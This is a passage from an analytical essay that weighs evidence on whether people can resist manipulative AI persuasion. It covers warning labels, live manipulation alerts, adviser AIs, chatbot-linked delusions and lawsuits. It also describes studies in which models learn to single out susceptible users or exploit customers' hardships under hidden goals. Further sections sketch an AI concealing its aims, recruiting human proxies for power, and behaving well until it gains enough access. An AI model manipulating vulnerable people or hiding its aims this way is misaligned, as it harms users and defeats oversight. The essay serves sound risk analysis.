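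Evidence on longer conversations is weaker. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) found that users played by language models accepted a manipulative AI's recommendation in 36% of scenarios when the AI could plan and had an extra turn, compared with 15% without the extra turn. But simulated users can be a poor guide. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced real participants with simulated ones, the share of Gemini's responses containing manipulative tactics rose from 30.3% to 64.5%.

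In experiments with real people, quiz takers followed Claude's advice less as the questions went on, while volunteers in the romance experiment came to trust their AI partner over a week. The most likely reason for the difference is that Claude kept giving bad advice that people could catch, whereas the romance partner asked for nothing suspicious until the last day. Small commitments are therefore most likely to accumulate when the early ones do not reveal the persuader's aim. To resist, even a well-informed person would then have to stay suspicious through months of useful help. None of these experiments followed real people through a series of requests that demanded increasing sacrifices, although researchers could do so ethically with small sums of money.

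## Whether knowledge, warnings and AI advisers protect people

The sceptics' claim requires people to be well informed, which involves several kinds of knowledge. Experiments suggest that these protect people to very different degrees. Knowing that the speaker is an AI barely changes how much it persuades people, but knowing that it may be trying to persuade them cuts its effect by about half.

### Intelligence

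In the 1960s the psychologist William McGuire argued that a message changes someone's mind only if they first understand it and then accept it. If R is the chance that they understand it, and Y is the chance that they accept it once they have understood it, the chance that it persuades them is

P = R × Y

More intelligent people understand more of what they hear but also find more faults in it. In an invented example, a less intelligent person who understands 30% of messages and accepts 90% of those is persuaded by 27% of all messages. A highly intelligent person who understands 95% and accepts 20% of those is persuaded by 19%. Someone in between, who understands 60% and accepts 60% of those, is the easiest to persuade, at 36%.

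In 1992, Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood combined the results of earlier experiments and found this peak in the middle for self-esteem but not for intelligence. More intelligent people were harder to persuade. One possible reason is that nearly everyone understood the messages, so only Y varied. Nearly everyone can probably understand today's AI models too, because the models can rephrase a point until the listener follows it. More capability would then help a persuader only by raising Y, the step at which intelligent people resist best.

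### Epistemic vigilance

The earlier arms-race argument implies that everyone has some built-in resistance to deception. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans evolved mental mechanisms for checking what others tell them, and that listening would not have stayed worthwhile without these mechanisms. They compare this to walking down a crowded street, where people are calm among strangers but keep track of where everyone is going, mostly without noticing, and pay more attention when someone behaves oddly.

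Experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert seemed to show that people automatically believe what they hear and examine it only afterwards. Participants read sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", supposedly about words in the Hopi language, each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When distracted from the signal, they tended to remember false sentences as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers used sentences whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic belief disappeared. This favours the sceptics, since people care a lot about whether an act would ruin them.

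Hugo Mercier, one of the co-authors, later wrote a book arguing that people are not gullible. leapsmag's *In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible?* lists the checks he thinks people make: whether a claim fits what they already believe, whether the argument makes sense, and whether the speaker is competent, has a good reputation and shares their interests. An AI assistant that has given someone good advice for a year would pass the checks on competence and reputation, whatever its aims. A well-informed person would then have to rely mainly on their own knowledge and on whether the argument makes sense.

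Critics doubt that vigilance catches many lies. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's 2006 review of deception experiments found that people correctly judged whether a statement was a lie or the truth 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Communication may work mostly because speakers are usually honest, and their honesty would not protect people from a persuader that lies whenever lying helps it.

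Vigilance can also break down in groups. Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* describes believers who did not welcome dissenters and made it hard for even a neutral observer to attend their meetings. Like the cult members described earlier, they had little contact with anyone who might have corrected them.

### Knowing the subject and knowing that it is an AI

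People who can recall little about a subject find it hard to test arguments about it. According to *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985), they tend to rely instead on superficial cues, such as who is speaking. This fits the finding that AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among listeners who knew more about the issue.

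Regulators have relied more on telling people that they are dealing with an AI. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies that provide chatbots to do this. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested a prominent AI label on British adults who talked to a chatbot about one of 60 policies. The chatbot moved people's views by 13.1 points with the label and 12.6 without it, and the researchers ruled out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. People learned nothing new from the label, because at least 98% of every group knew they had talked to an AI.

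Labels on written messages do no better. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 94.6% of the participants who saw a label naming an AI or a human author believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how much the messages persuaded them. Earlier evidence was more mixed. The survey by Noels and colleagues describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they believed an AI had written them. But people can rate an argument poorly and still change their minds because of it.

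These results suggest that Hackenburg and colleagues would have found much the same gap between AI and expert persuaders if they had told listeners which partners were AI.

### Knowing what the AI is trying to do

A third group in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which were to argue for a named position using facts and evidence and to conceal its goal. This group's views moved by 6.3 points, half as far as those of people who saw neither. They argued back more, and they sent slightly more messages than the people without a label, so leaving early doesn't explain the smaller shift.

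A general warning may protect people about as well as seeing an AI's instructions, which an AI with hostile aims would not publish. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, showed some of their 3,208 American participants a few sentences explaining that people can prompt AI models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. Across two experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48%. Also telling some participants which side the model would take made no detectable further difference, perhaps because they could see that from its first reply.

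People who knew about the persuasion still changed their views, but this does not prove that they reasoned badly, because most political issues have good arguments on both sides and a fact is worth knowing regardless of who supplies it.

Halving the average shift could reduce ruinous acts by much more than half. In the invented bell-curve example from the section on model size, a 10-point shift led to about three-quarters fewer ruinous acts than a 20-point shift.

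Warnings do not always work, though. In the e-book experiment, Salvi and colleagues told one group that the chatbot would promote certain books and labelled those books as sponsored. In that group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without the warning, a difference that could be due to chance. People may not have minded, since a sponsored book can be as good as any other.

The same experiment also suggests that hiding an aim makes persuasion less effective. When the researchers told the chatbot to conceal its intent, fewer people noticed the promotion, but only 40.7% chose a sponsored book. A manipulator dealing with a suspicious person may have to push less hard to avoid being noticed.

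### Inoculation and live warnings

McGuire also proposed that seeing weakened versions of arguments in advance could help people resist persuasion, much as a vaccine helps them resist disease. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a large test of this idea on YouTube, where about 5.4 million users saw 90-second advertisements containing weak examples of tricks such as scapegoating and emotional language.

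People who can recognise a trick may not be able to resist it. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites five studies in which inoculation made people better at identifying emotional manipulation, but not at telling true claims from false ones unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

In one experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with an AI that slipped in manipulative recommendations. Briefing people beforehand did not significantly reduce how often they followed the recommendations. Alerts from a separate monitoring AI, shown as the manipulation happened, cut the rate from 71.7% to 53.7%. Yet people who received these alerts reported no more awareness of manipulation than the others, and 80% of all participants flagged no manipulative messages. The result is tentative because each group had about 30 people.

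*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested more detailed live warnings on 488 Americans. Participants asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. After the third reply, about half of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the interface tagged manipulative replies, and they could click to see the tactic and the aim it might serve.

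| What people learned | Experiment | Change in the AI's effect |
|---|---|---|
| They were talking to an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | None detected |
| The chatbot would promote labelled books | Salvi and colleagues | None detected |
| AI models can be prompted to persuade | Orchinik and Rand | About half |
| The chatbot's position and instructions | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Half |
| Its tactics and harmful aim, as it used them | Smith and colleagues | 78% smaller |

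The live warnings cut the average shift from 15.3 points to 3.3. But people's shifts varied widely, with a standard deviation of 22.6 points in the group that saw warnings. If the shifts followed a bell curve, about 23% of that group would still have moved at least 20 points towards the harmful aim, compared with about 43% of the group that didn't see warnings. Some of this variation probably arose just because people placed a slider differently the second time.

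The warnings also lowered people's opinion of the chatbot more than their intention to follow its advice. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) found a similar gap. After people learned that a chatbot had been adapting to signals from their bodies, their ratings of it changed more clearly than their attitudes did. Everyone learned this halfway through, so the order of the conversations could explain some of the difference.

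The most serious limitation is that the system built by Smith and colleagues read the chatbot's own plan, which named the tactic in advance, so it did not have to detect anything. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two human judges agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier barely agreed with them. The 78% reduction is therefore what near-perfect detection might achieve.

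### Competing persuaders

Hearing the opposing argument can also protect people, without anyone having to detect manipulation. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two statements about an unfamiliar technology was true. About half the participants started with a mistaken general belief about it. After they read a debate between two copies of the same AI model, the share with the right answer rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Talking to a single AI that argued for one answer, sometimes the wrong one, did not improve accuracy.

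Debate helped, but more than four in ten people still chose the wrong answer. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) describes a smaller experiment in which 16 of 27 people changed their opinion after talking to chatbots that all disagreed with them, compared with 9 of 29 when the chatbots were balanced.

In June 2025, a writer who worked for Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, opened a market on whether the site's users could persuade him to settle that same market as "yes". He promised to try very hard to settle it as "no" and privately gave himself about an 80% chance of succeeding. Users sent him cat pictures, threatened him with bad ratings and offered to donate to charity. One said he would cut off his own toes. After a month, the writer gave in, mainly because of about $4,000 in donations and one persistent user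 who had a side bet with his son.

The writer concluded that persuasion works like a thermostat, because the harder one side pushed, the harder the other pushed back. Commenters doubted this. One pointed out that peer pressure works the other way, since each person who joins in encourages others to join. The same commenter objected that someone had in effect bought the result for $4,000. Under this report's definitions, much of the result did come from trade rather than persuasion.

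The thermostat also works only if there are people on both sides. Users who had bet on "no" had a reason to push back, but nobody has a similar stake in a private conversation between a person and a chatbot. Another commenter asked whether the person should bring their own AI, trained to criticise the persuader.

### An adviser as capable as the persuader

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had imagined a similar arrangement, in which a person's own AI systems read incoming messages first and explain what each is meant to achieve. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, asked him how such a system could tell a patient manipulator from someone having an ordinary conversation.

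Christiano replied that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. If a manipulator writes many messages and sends the one it expects to work best, an equally capable adviser can make the same prediction about that message and warn the person.

He also sketched an argument for a simple case. Let X be the judgement a woman would reach about some act after ideal deliberation, and let I be everything the manipulator knows. The manipulator uses I to choose a message M. Her adviser sees the message and her reaction to it, and then forms its best estimate of X, called A. If the adviser knows everything in I, then on average, as far as the manipulator can predict,

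E[A | I, M] = E[X | I]

The right-hand side does not contain M, because a message chosen using only I adds no information about X. No message can therefore be expected to move the adviser's estimate in the manipulator's favour. Suppose a frightening story makes this woman 30 points more willing to give up her savings, whether or not doing so is wise. If her willingness rises from 20 to 50 after she hears the story, the adviser subtracts 30 and concludes that her considered view has not changed.

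The adviser thus does what the ideal listener does in theory, for someone who cannot do it herself. But the result depends on the strong assumptions that the adviser is on her side, is as capable as the manipulator and knows everything the manipulator knows, including about other people. She must also listen to the adviser, and the experiments with live warnings suggest that people only partly do. Christiano himself noted that nobody has a definition of ideal deliberation.

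Trust may be the hardest of these to secure, because an adviser as capable as a society-level system could itself manipulate people dangerously. A weaker adviser might be easier to trust but also easier to fool. Carro and colleagues found that debate mostly failed to make weaker AI judges more accurate, and sometimes seemed to make them less so.

The text classifier's poor performance is only weak evidence against Christiano's view, because its task was to name tactics, and predicting effects may be easier. The reward model described earlier helped AI systems persuade by predicting how much each reply would sway someone. It could equally help an adviser spot the most persuasive replies.

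Wei Dai had in mind an attack that is harder to defend against, in which an AI imitates a normal conversation about philosophy or about what a person ought to do, but chooses every remark to lead them to a particular conclusion. That conclusion might rest on a philosophical mistake that neither the person nor an AI adviser could detect, because nobody knows which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to the truth about such questions.

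Christiano answered that the adviser would eventually notice a pattern. Suppose an ordinary remark is equally likely to favour the conclusion or count against it, and the manipulator thinks of five remarks each time and picks the most favourable. Ten remarks in a row would all be favourable about 0.1% of the time in an ordinary conversation, but about 73% of the time with the manipulator. However, someone who sincerely held the view, or who had found that the evidence supported it, might also make ten favourable remarks in a row. The adviser never sees the remarks that the speaker rejected, so it may be unable to tell the difference. Christiano thought this problem would arise only when the right answer depended on things that other people knew and the adviser did not.

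Screening could also harm honest conversation. Wei Dai worried that if advisers treated unexpected changes of mind as signs of manipulation, people would avoid telling each other about them. Moral progress would then depend on which ideas the advisers expected and let through.

An AI adviser would probably be most useful against straightforward material losses. If someone is being persuaded to give away their house, for example, the adviser can check who would receive it and where the owner would live afterwards. It would be less useful to someone deciding whether to leak an employer's secrets for a cause, because manipulation could also change what that person would conclude after calm reflection, which is the standard for judging whether the leak is self-harmful.

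## When the persuader can choose its targets

The sceptics' claim is about persuading a person picked in advance. Perhaps no system could talk one particular prison guard into opening a gate, but a persuader that only needs any guard to open any gate can look for the guard who is easiest to persuade.

### How many people are within reach

Let F(c) be the share of people whose persuasion threshold for some act is no higher than c. If N people use a system of capability c, the number within its reach is

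N × F(c)

OpenAI says its products have more than a billion active users, as businessnovinite.bg's *OpenAI има над 1 млрд. активни потребители за по-малко от 4 години* reports. Suppose one person in 100,000 is susceptible, which is an invented figure. Then

1,000,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10,000

If the threshold is an even chance of success, at least 5,000 of those people would on average do the act, even if the sceptics are right about the other 99.999%.

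Experiments of the usual size would probably miss people this rare. The manipulation studies by Akbulut and colleagues had 10,101 participants, so they had about a 10% chance of including even one such person.

The persuader would also have difficulty finding susceptible people. Suppose it has a test that flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. Among a billion users, the test would flag 9,000 susceptible people and about 10 million others, so only about one in 1,100 of those flagged would be susceptible. A persuader that made an alarming request to all of them would soon attract news coverage. But a chatbot can keep testing as it talks. After three such tests with independent errors, about 7,300 susceptible people and 1,000 others would remain. Real errors would overlap, because someone who seems gullible in one conversation probably seems gullible in the next.

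People also differ in whom they find persuasive. Some writers on AI risk argue that no politician, salesperson or cult leader can win over most people, but that most people would fall for at least one of them, so a system that could imitate them all would succeed with nearly everyone. If each of 20 styles of persuasion worked on an independent 5% of people, 64% would be susceptible to at least one. If the same credulous people fell for every style, the figure would still be 5%. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalising political arguments had only a small benefit, which suggests that changing the style adds little, at least for opinions.

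### Chatbots and delusions

The best evidence that some people have low thresholds comes from harm that nobody seems to have intended. Doctors and journalists have described people whose delusions began or worsened during long conversations with chatbots, a pattern many call AI psychosis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, notes that this is not an established diagnosis and that the evidence cannot show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

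*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a person's existing vulnerabilities interact with two common chatbot faults, sycophancy (flattering and agreeing) and hallucination (making things up). If a man suspects that his neighbours are spying on him, a friend will probably doubt it, but a chatbot may agree and invent supporting evidence. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient with drug-induced psychosis whose delusions a chatbot then backed up.

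*Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) reports on an analysis in which chatbots frequently reinforced delusional and even dangerous beliefs. Because the users were already known to be delusional, the analysis cannot show how often ordinary conversations lead to delusions.

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) studied 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for mentions of AI and kept the patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. They judged that chatbot use had worsened the psychosis of 28 people, or about one in 7,700 of the 215,712.

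The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases, and to have triggered symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. But 17 of the 28 people were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 psychotic patients who had used chatbots harmlessly. People may therefore be most susceptible when an illness is just beginning, before they or their families have recognised it.

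The true number could be higher, because the search could find only cases in which a clinician had asked about chatbots and written down the answer. It could also be lower, because someone becoming psychotic may talk to a chatbot about their delusions without the chatbot making them worse. According to *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, people with psychosis have included the technology of their day in their delusions for more than a century.

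OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of all ChatGPT users whose conversations show signs of each of three problems in a given week. The last column assumes 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
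| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These figures help estimate how many vulnerable people a popular chatbot talks to, but they don't count the people ChatGPT harmed. Some people appear in more than one row, and OpenAI warns that detecting such rare conversations requires tolerating some false alarms. The figures also show that a developer can already identify vulnerable people automatically, at least roughly. A manipulator with the same access could do so too.

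### Causation and base rates

Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* summarises a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026 that linked long ChatGPT conversations to at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting in 2025. It adds that these links do not establish that the chatbot caused any of them.

About 720,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, or roughly nine in every 100,000. At that rate, about 81,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect, and many of them would have used it shortly before. A suicide after a conversation with ChatGPT is therefore weak evidence that the conversation caused it.

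By the same arithmetic, if chatbots raised the rate by 1%, about 800 more people would die each year, and nobody could detect the increase by counting reported cases. Chatbots may also prevent some suicides by referring people to sources of help, and those cases rarely reach a court or a newspaper.

Comparing models could provide better evidence. Many of the reported cases involved GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model that OpenAI has since retired. Of the 28 interactions that Bergson and colleagues identified, 24 appeared in the records after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. But that period is about 57% of the time they covered, and far more people were using chatbots by then, so the timing is only weak evidence. A clear fall in new cases after GPT-4o's retirement, while chatbot use kept growing, would be stronger evidence.

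GPT-4o's successors are more capable and seem to be safer. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI's newer models followed the company's safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. If GPT-4o did cause some of the harm, it did so without exceptional capability, and its training mattered more than its capability.

None of this refutes the sceptics' claim, because someone with delusions does not know the relevant facts and often cannot reflect calmly. A chatbot that agrees with a user's fears is also following the user more than leading them. Getting the same person to do something the system had chosen could be much harder. But a persuader with millions of users could look for people already close to doing what it wanted.

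### The lawsuits in late 2026

By December 2026, San Francisco judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In one, a father alleges that ChatGPT drew his 15-year-old son into dark philosophical discussions and, when the boy expressed suicidal thoughts, neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services.

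The coordinated cases, some of which also name Microsoft, are at an early stage. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers only in August. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, which would make it subject to strict liability for defects, or a service, as OpenAI argues.

OpenAI denies responsibility for the death of a 16-year-old in California whose parents sued in 2025. In a response quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, the company blames the boy's misuse and unauthorised use of ChatGPT. An earlier case against Character.AI over the death of a 14-year-old in Florida ended in a settlement on undisclosed terms, according to the Russian news report *Исследование* (2026).

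Eight American states also sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida did in June, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states mainly allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. They also allege that the company used flattery and imitation of human emotion to make people dependent on ChatGPT, which is closer to an accusation of manipulation.

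Other cases are about violence against third parties. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked a Florida court to dismiss three suits over a university shooting, arguing that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information. In the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, a ChatGPT user killed eight people and then herself in February 2026. The plaintiffs there mainly allege that OpenAI closed her account over violent content without telling the police.

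On 3 December a federal judge in California ordered most of the Tumbler Ridge conversations to be made public, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). Conversation logs are unusually good evidence because they record exactly what the chatbot wrote, but they cannot show what the person would have done without the chatbot. A complaint also naturally quotes the worst passages.

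### Training that singles out susceptible people

A model can learn to target susceptible people without anyone telling it to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to win approval from simulated users, as a company might train a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up ratings. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drug abuse. Most approved of sensible advice, but some approved when the chatbot encouraged them.

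Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the models learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The table uses invented approval rates to show why training favours this behaviour.

| Model's behaviour | Approval from the 98% | Approval from the 2% | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible advice for everyone | 80% | 40% | 79.2% |
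| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Harmful encouragement only for the 2% | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

Targeting raises overall approval by only one percentage point in this example, but training pushes a model towards whatever earns more approval, however small the gain.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem when 2% of users were susceptible, because the trained models scored the same as the original. Adding safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Using another AI model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings but backfired in one, where a booking assistant that had learned to lie about failed bookings stopped lying but learned to talk customers out of booking.

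The users in these experiments were other language models, and their profiles made the susceptible ones fairly easy to recognise. The trained models had at most 27 billion parameters. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the models became no more harmful than with one or two steps. Slow manipulation may therefore be harder to learn this way, though better training methods could change that.

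In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether commercial assistants exploit what customers reveal about themselves. They asked 15 models to advise on everyday decisions, then secretly instructed each model to promote the option it had not recommended. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money could take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times without the instruction, but when told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's money troubles as a reason to accept.

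| Model | Replies that pushed the option it was told to promote |
|---|---|
| Nine open models, average | 54.1% |
| Three Gemini models | 86.5% to 91.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.3% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 2.1% or less |

To measure targeting, the researchers compared customers who revealed a vulnerability with customers who said the opposite, for example that money was no problem. Let e be the share of replies that used the customer's situation as a reason to take the promoted option. The targeting effect is

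τ = (e with goal − e without goal, vulnerable customers) − (e with goal − e without goal, other customers)

Among the open models, τ was 10.4 percentage points for money trouble and 6.7 for distress. Twelve of the 15 models exploited at least one of these two vulnerabilities. Customers who said they had nobody to talk to were no more exposed than others, and those who knew little about the subject were slightly less exposed.

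The newest Gemini model had some of the largest effects, at 21.6 points for money trouble and 19.4 for distress, while the two newer GPT models showed no significant targeting. So more capable models do not necessarily exploit people more, and developers can apparently train them not to. Jiang and colleagues did not measure whether any customer would have followed the advice. They mention that participants in Sabour and colleagues' experiment still rated manipulative advisers as helpful, so the targets of such advice may not complain.

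### Willing proxies

A system that wanted power could also look for people who would be glad to help it. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that such a system could choose many ambitious people, help them all, and put more effort into those who made progress. Twentieth-century dictators could order their subjects to build almost anything, so if one of these people gained that much power, they could probably provide whatever the AI needed to stop depending on humans.

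An ambitious politician who accepts free and excellent advice from an AI is not harming himself, as far as he can tell. If the AI later discarded him, his choice would have been ruinous, but only because he was wrong about the AI's aims. The AI would have had to hide those aims from him, but not overcome his concern for his own interests.

Backing many people makes up for a low chance of success with each. If each of 1,000 proxies had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of taking power, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

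1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

But the same arithmetic applies to exposure. If each proxy had a one-in-1,000 chance of revealing the scheme, the scheme would stay secret only 37% of the time, and with a one-in-100 chance it almost never would. Proxies may also compete for the same office, so their chances of winning are not independent.

The essay responds to a friend who thought that other people have already taken the easy opportunities to gain power, as in an efficient market. Societies also react. An attacker can take control of a computer suddenly, but people notice strange events, warn each other and push back. The essay argues that revolutions happen anyway, that a patient system could wait for a crisis as Lenin did, and that AI itself may cause one by putting many people out of work.

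History partly supports both of them, since people have seized countries but most who tried failed. A commenter on the essay adds that if AI made everyone more persuasive, more people would compete for power, and power might end up more evenly spread. That depends on whether the best systems are widely available.

The essay also suggests that a persuader could target people who already have power, such as the heads of AI companies, who tend to expect AI to go well. People are also usually biased towards things they helped create. A system that had won over such a company's leaders could reach hundreds of millions of users and put hidden flaws into software that others rely on.

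But a persuader that targets only powerful people loses most of the advantage of having many people to try. If 1,000 people had enough power to be worth targeting and one in 100,000 were susceptible, the expected number of susceptible targets would be 0.01. Powerful people also have advisers and rivals who watch for undue influence. The plan would therefore work only if the targets were much more susceptible than average or already shared the persuader's aim.

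### Harm without self-harmful persuasion

A dangerous AI system could get many of the things it needs from people without asking them to do anything they see as harmful to themselves. It could pay a courier to carry a package, and the courier would benefit from the job. It could lie to a laboratory worker about the purpose of an experiment. Both would be acting sensibly given what they knew, even if their combined work led to a catastrophe that killed them.

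Doing useful work may be the most reliable substitute for persuasion. A company that gives an assistant access to its accounts because the assistant does good work has not been tricked, and the results so far may justify each extension of access. An assistant that intended to misuse the access would only have to behave well until it had enough. The defences against persuasion described earlier would do little, because the assistant would not be arguing for anything.

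Some harm requires no human cooperation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without needing to persuade anyone to let them in. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states' complaints against OpenAI cite the company's admissions about the incident.

The sceptics can reply that these substitutes have limits too. Payments leave records, false stories can be exposed when the people involved compare notes, and organisations usually require several people to approve anything dangerous. An AI that could overcome anyone's judgement could ignore such checks, so it matters if no AI can, but that would rule out only the easiest route to catastrophe. Assessing how well guarded the other routes are requires looking at banks, laboratories and computer security, where the persuasion threshold is of little help.

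### Damage to collective reasoning

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, described in 2020 how persuasive AI could do great harm without dramatically affecting any one person. He imagined tools that test which messages spread best, chatbots that learn from millions of conversations, and coaches that advise people on how to win someone over. He expected these tools to improve gradually and defences to improve as well, but thought society would still end up somewhat worse at reasoning together.

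Even a modest decline worried him, because a society that reasons badly is slower to notice and solve its problems, including the risks from AI. The time left to prevent a catastrophe could run out well before any AI seized power. He also thought worse reasoning could make wars and revolutions more likely. He thought there was about a 5% chance that the problem was more important than making AI systems pursue the right aims.

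Small advantages can matter because ideologies compete. Suppose two ideologies start with equal numbers of followers, and better tools increase the size of one relative to the other by 10% in each round of recruitment. After 25 rounds it would have about 11 times as many followers, since 1.1²⁵ ≈ 10.8. Kokotajlo expected competition to produce fewer, stronger and more uniform ideologies, since the largest would have the most data and money to improve their tools.

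A more hopeful commenter argued that new media such as print start out controlled by a few groups and become more truthful as more people contribute. Kokotajlo doubted this. He thought science and the stock market reward people for being right, but religion and politics mostly do not.

His argument avoids the sceptics' objections almost entirely, because it doesn't require anyone to act clearly against their own interests. It is also hard to test, because the experiments on political opinions show that AI can change people's views, but not whether a society would reason worse if every side used it. The damage could be small if rival persuaders mostly cancel each other out. But if they persuade people to stop trusting evidence in general, it could be large even when no side wins.

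### What developers' policies assume

OpenAI's 2023 policy reserved its Critical level for systems that could persuade almost anyone. A system able to ruin 10,000 people out of a billion would fall far short of that level, although many would call the result a catastrophe.

In 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability. That fits the evidence on delusions, where a model's tendency to agree with users seems to have mattered more than its general ability. In October of that year, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models. These tests would be less useful for a model that behaved well with nearly everyone, as the models trained by Williams and colleagues did.

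Google still has its exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. The threshold is based on harm at a severe scale, not on what almost anyone could be persuaded to do, so small effects on many people or severe harm to a few thousand could in principle count. But a model has to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically", and it is unclear whether severe effects on one person in 100,000 would qualify.

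As King describes it, the threshold is also about people who misuse a model in direct conversations. It applies less well to a model that manipulates people because training rewarded that, or one that gains influence through payment or useful work. King writes that Google DeepMind will next study sound, images, video and the ability to act independently, which would cover some of these cases.

Neither company could rely on ordinary experiments to find the rarest effects before release. A study would need about 300,000 participants to have a 95% chance of including at least one person with a susceptibility that affects one in 100,000 people, and identifying that person would still require an unethical test. Monitoring real use, as OpenAI did for its weekly estimates, can cover enough people, but only after they have started using the model.
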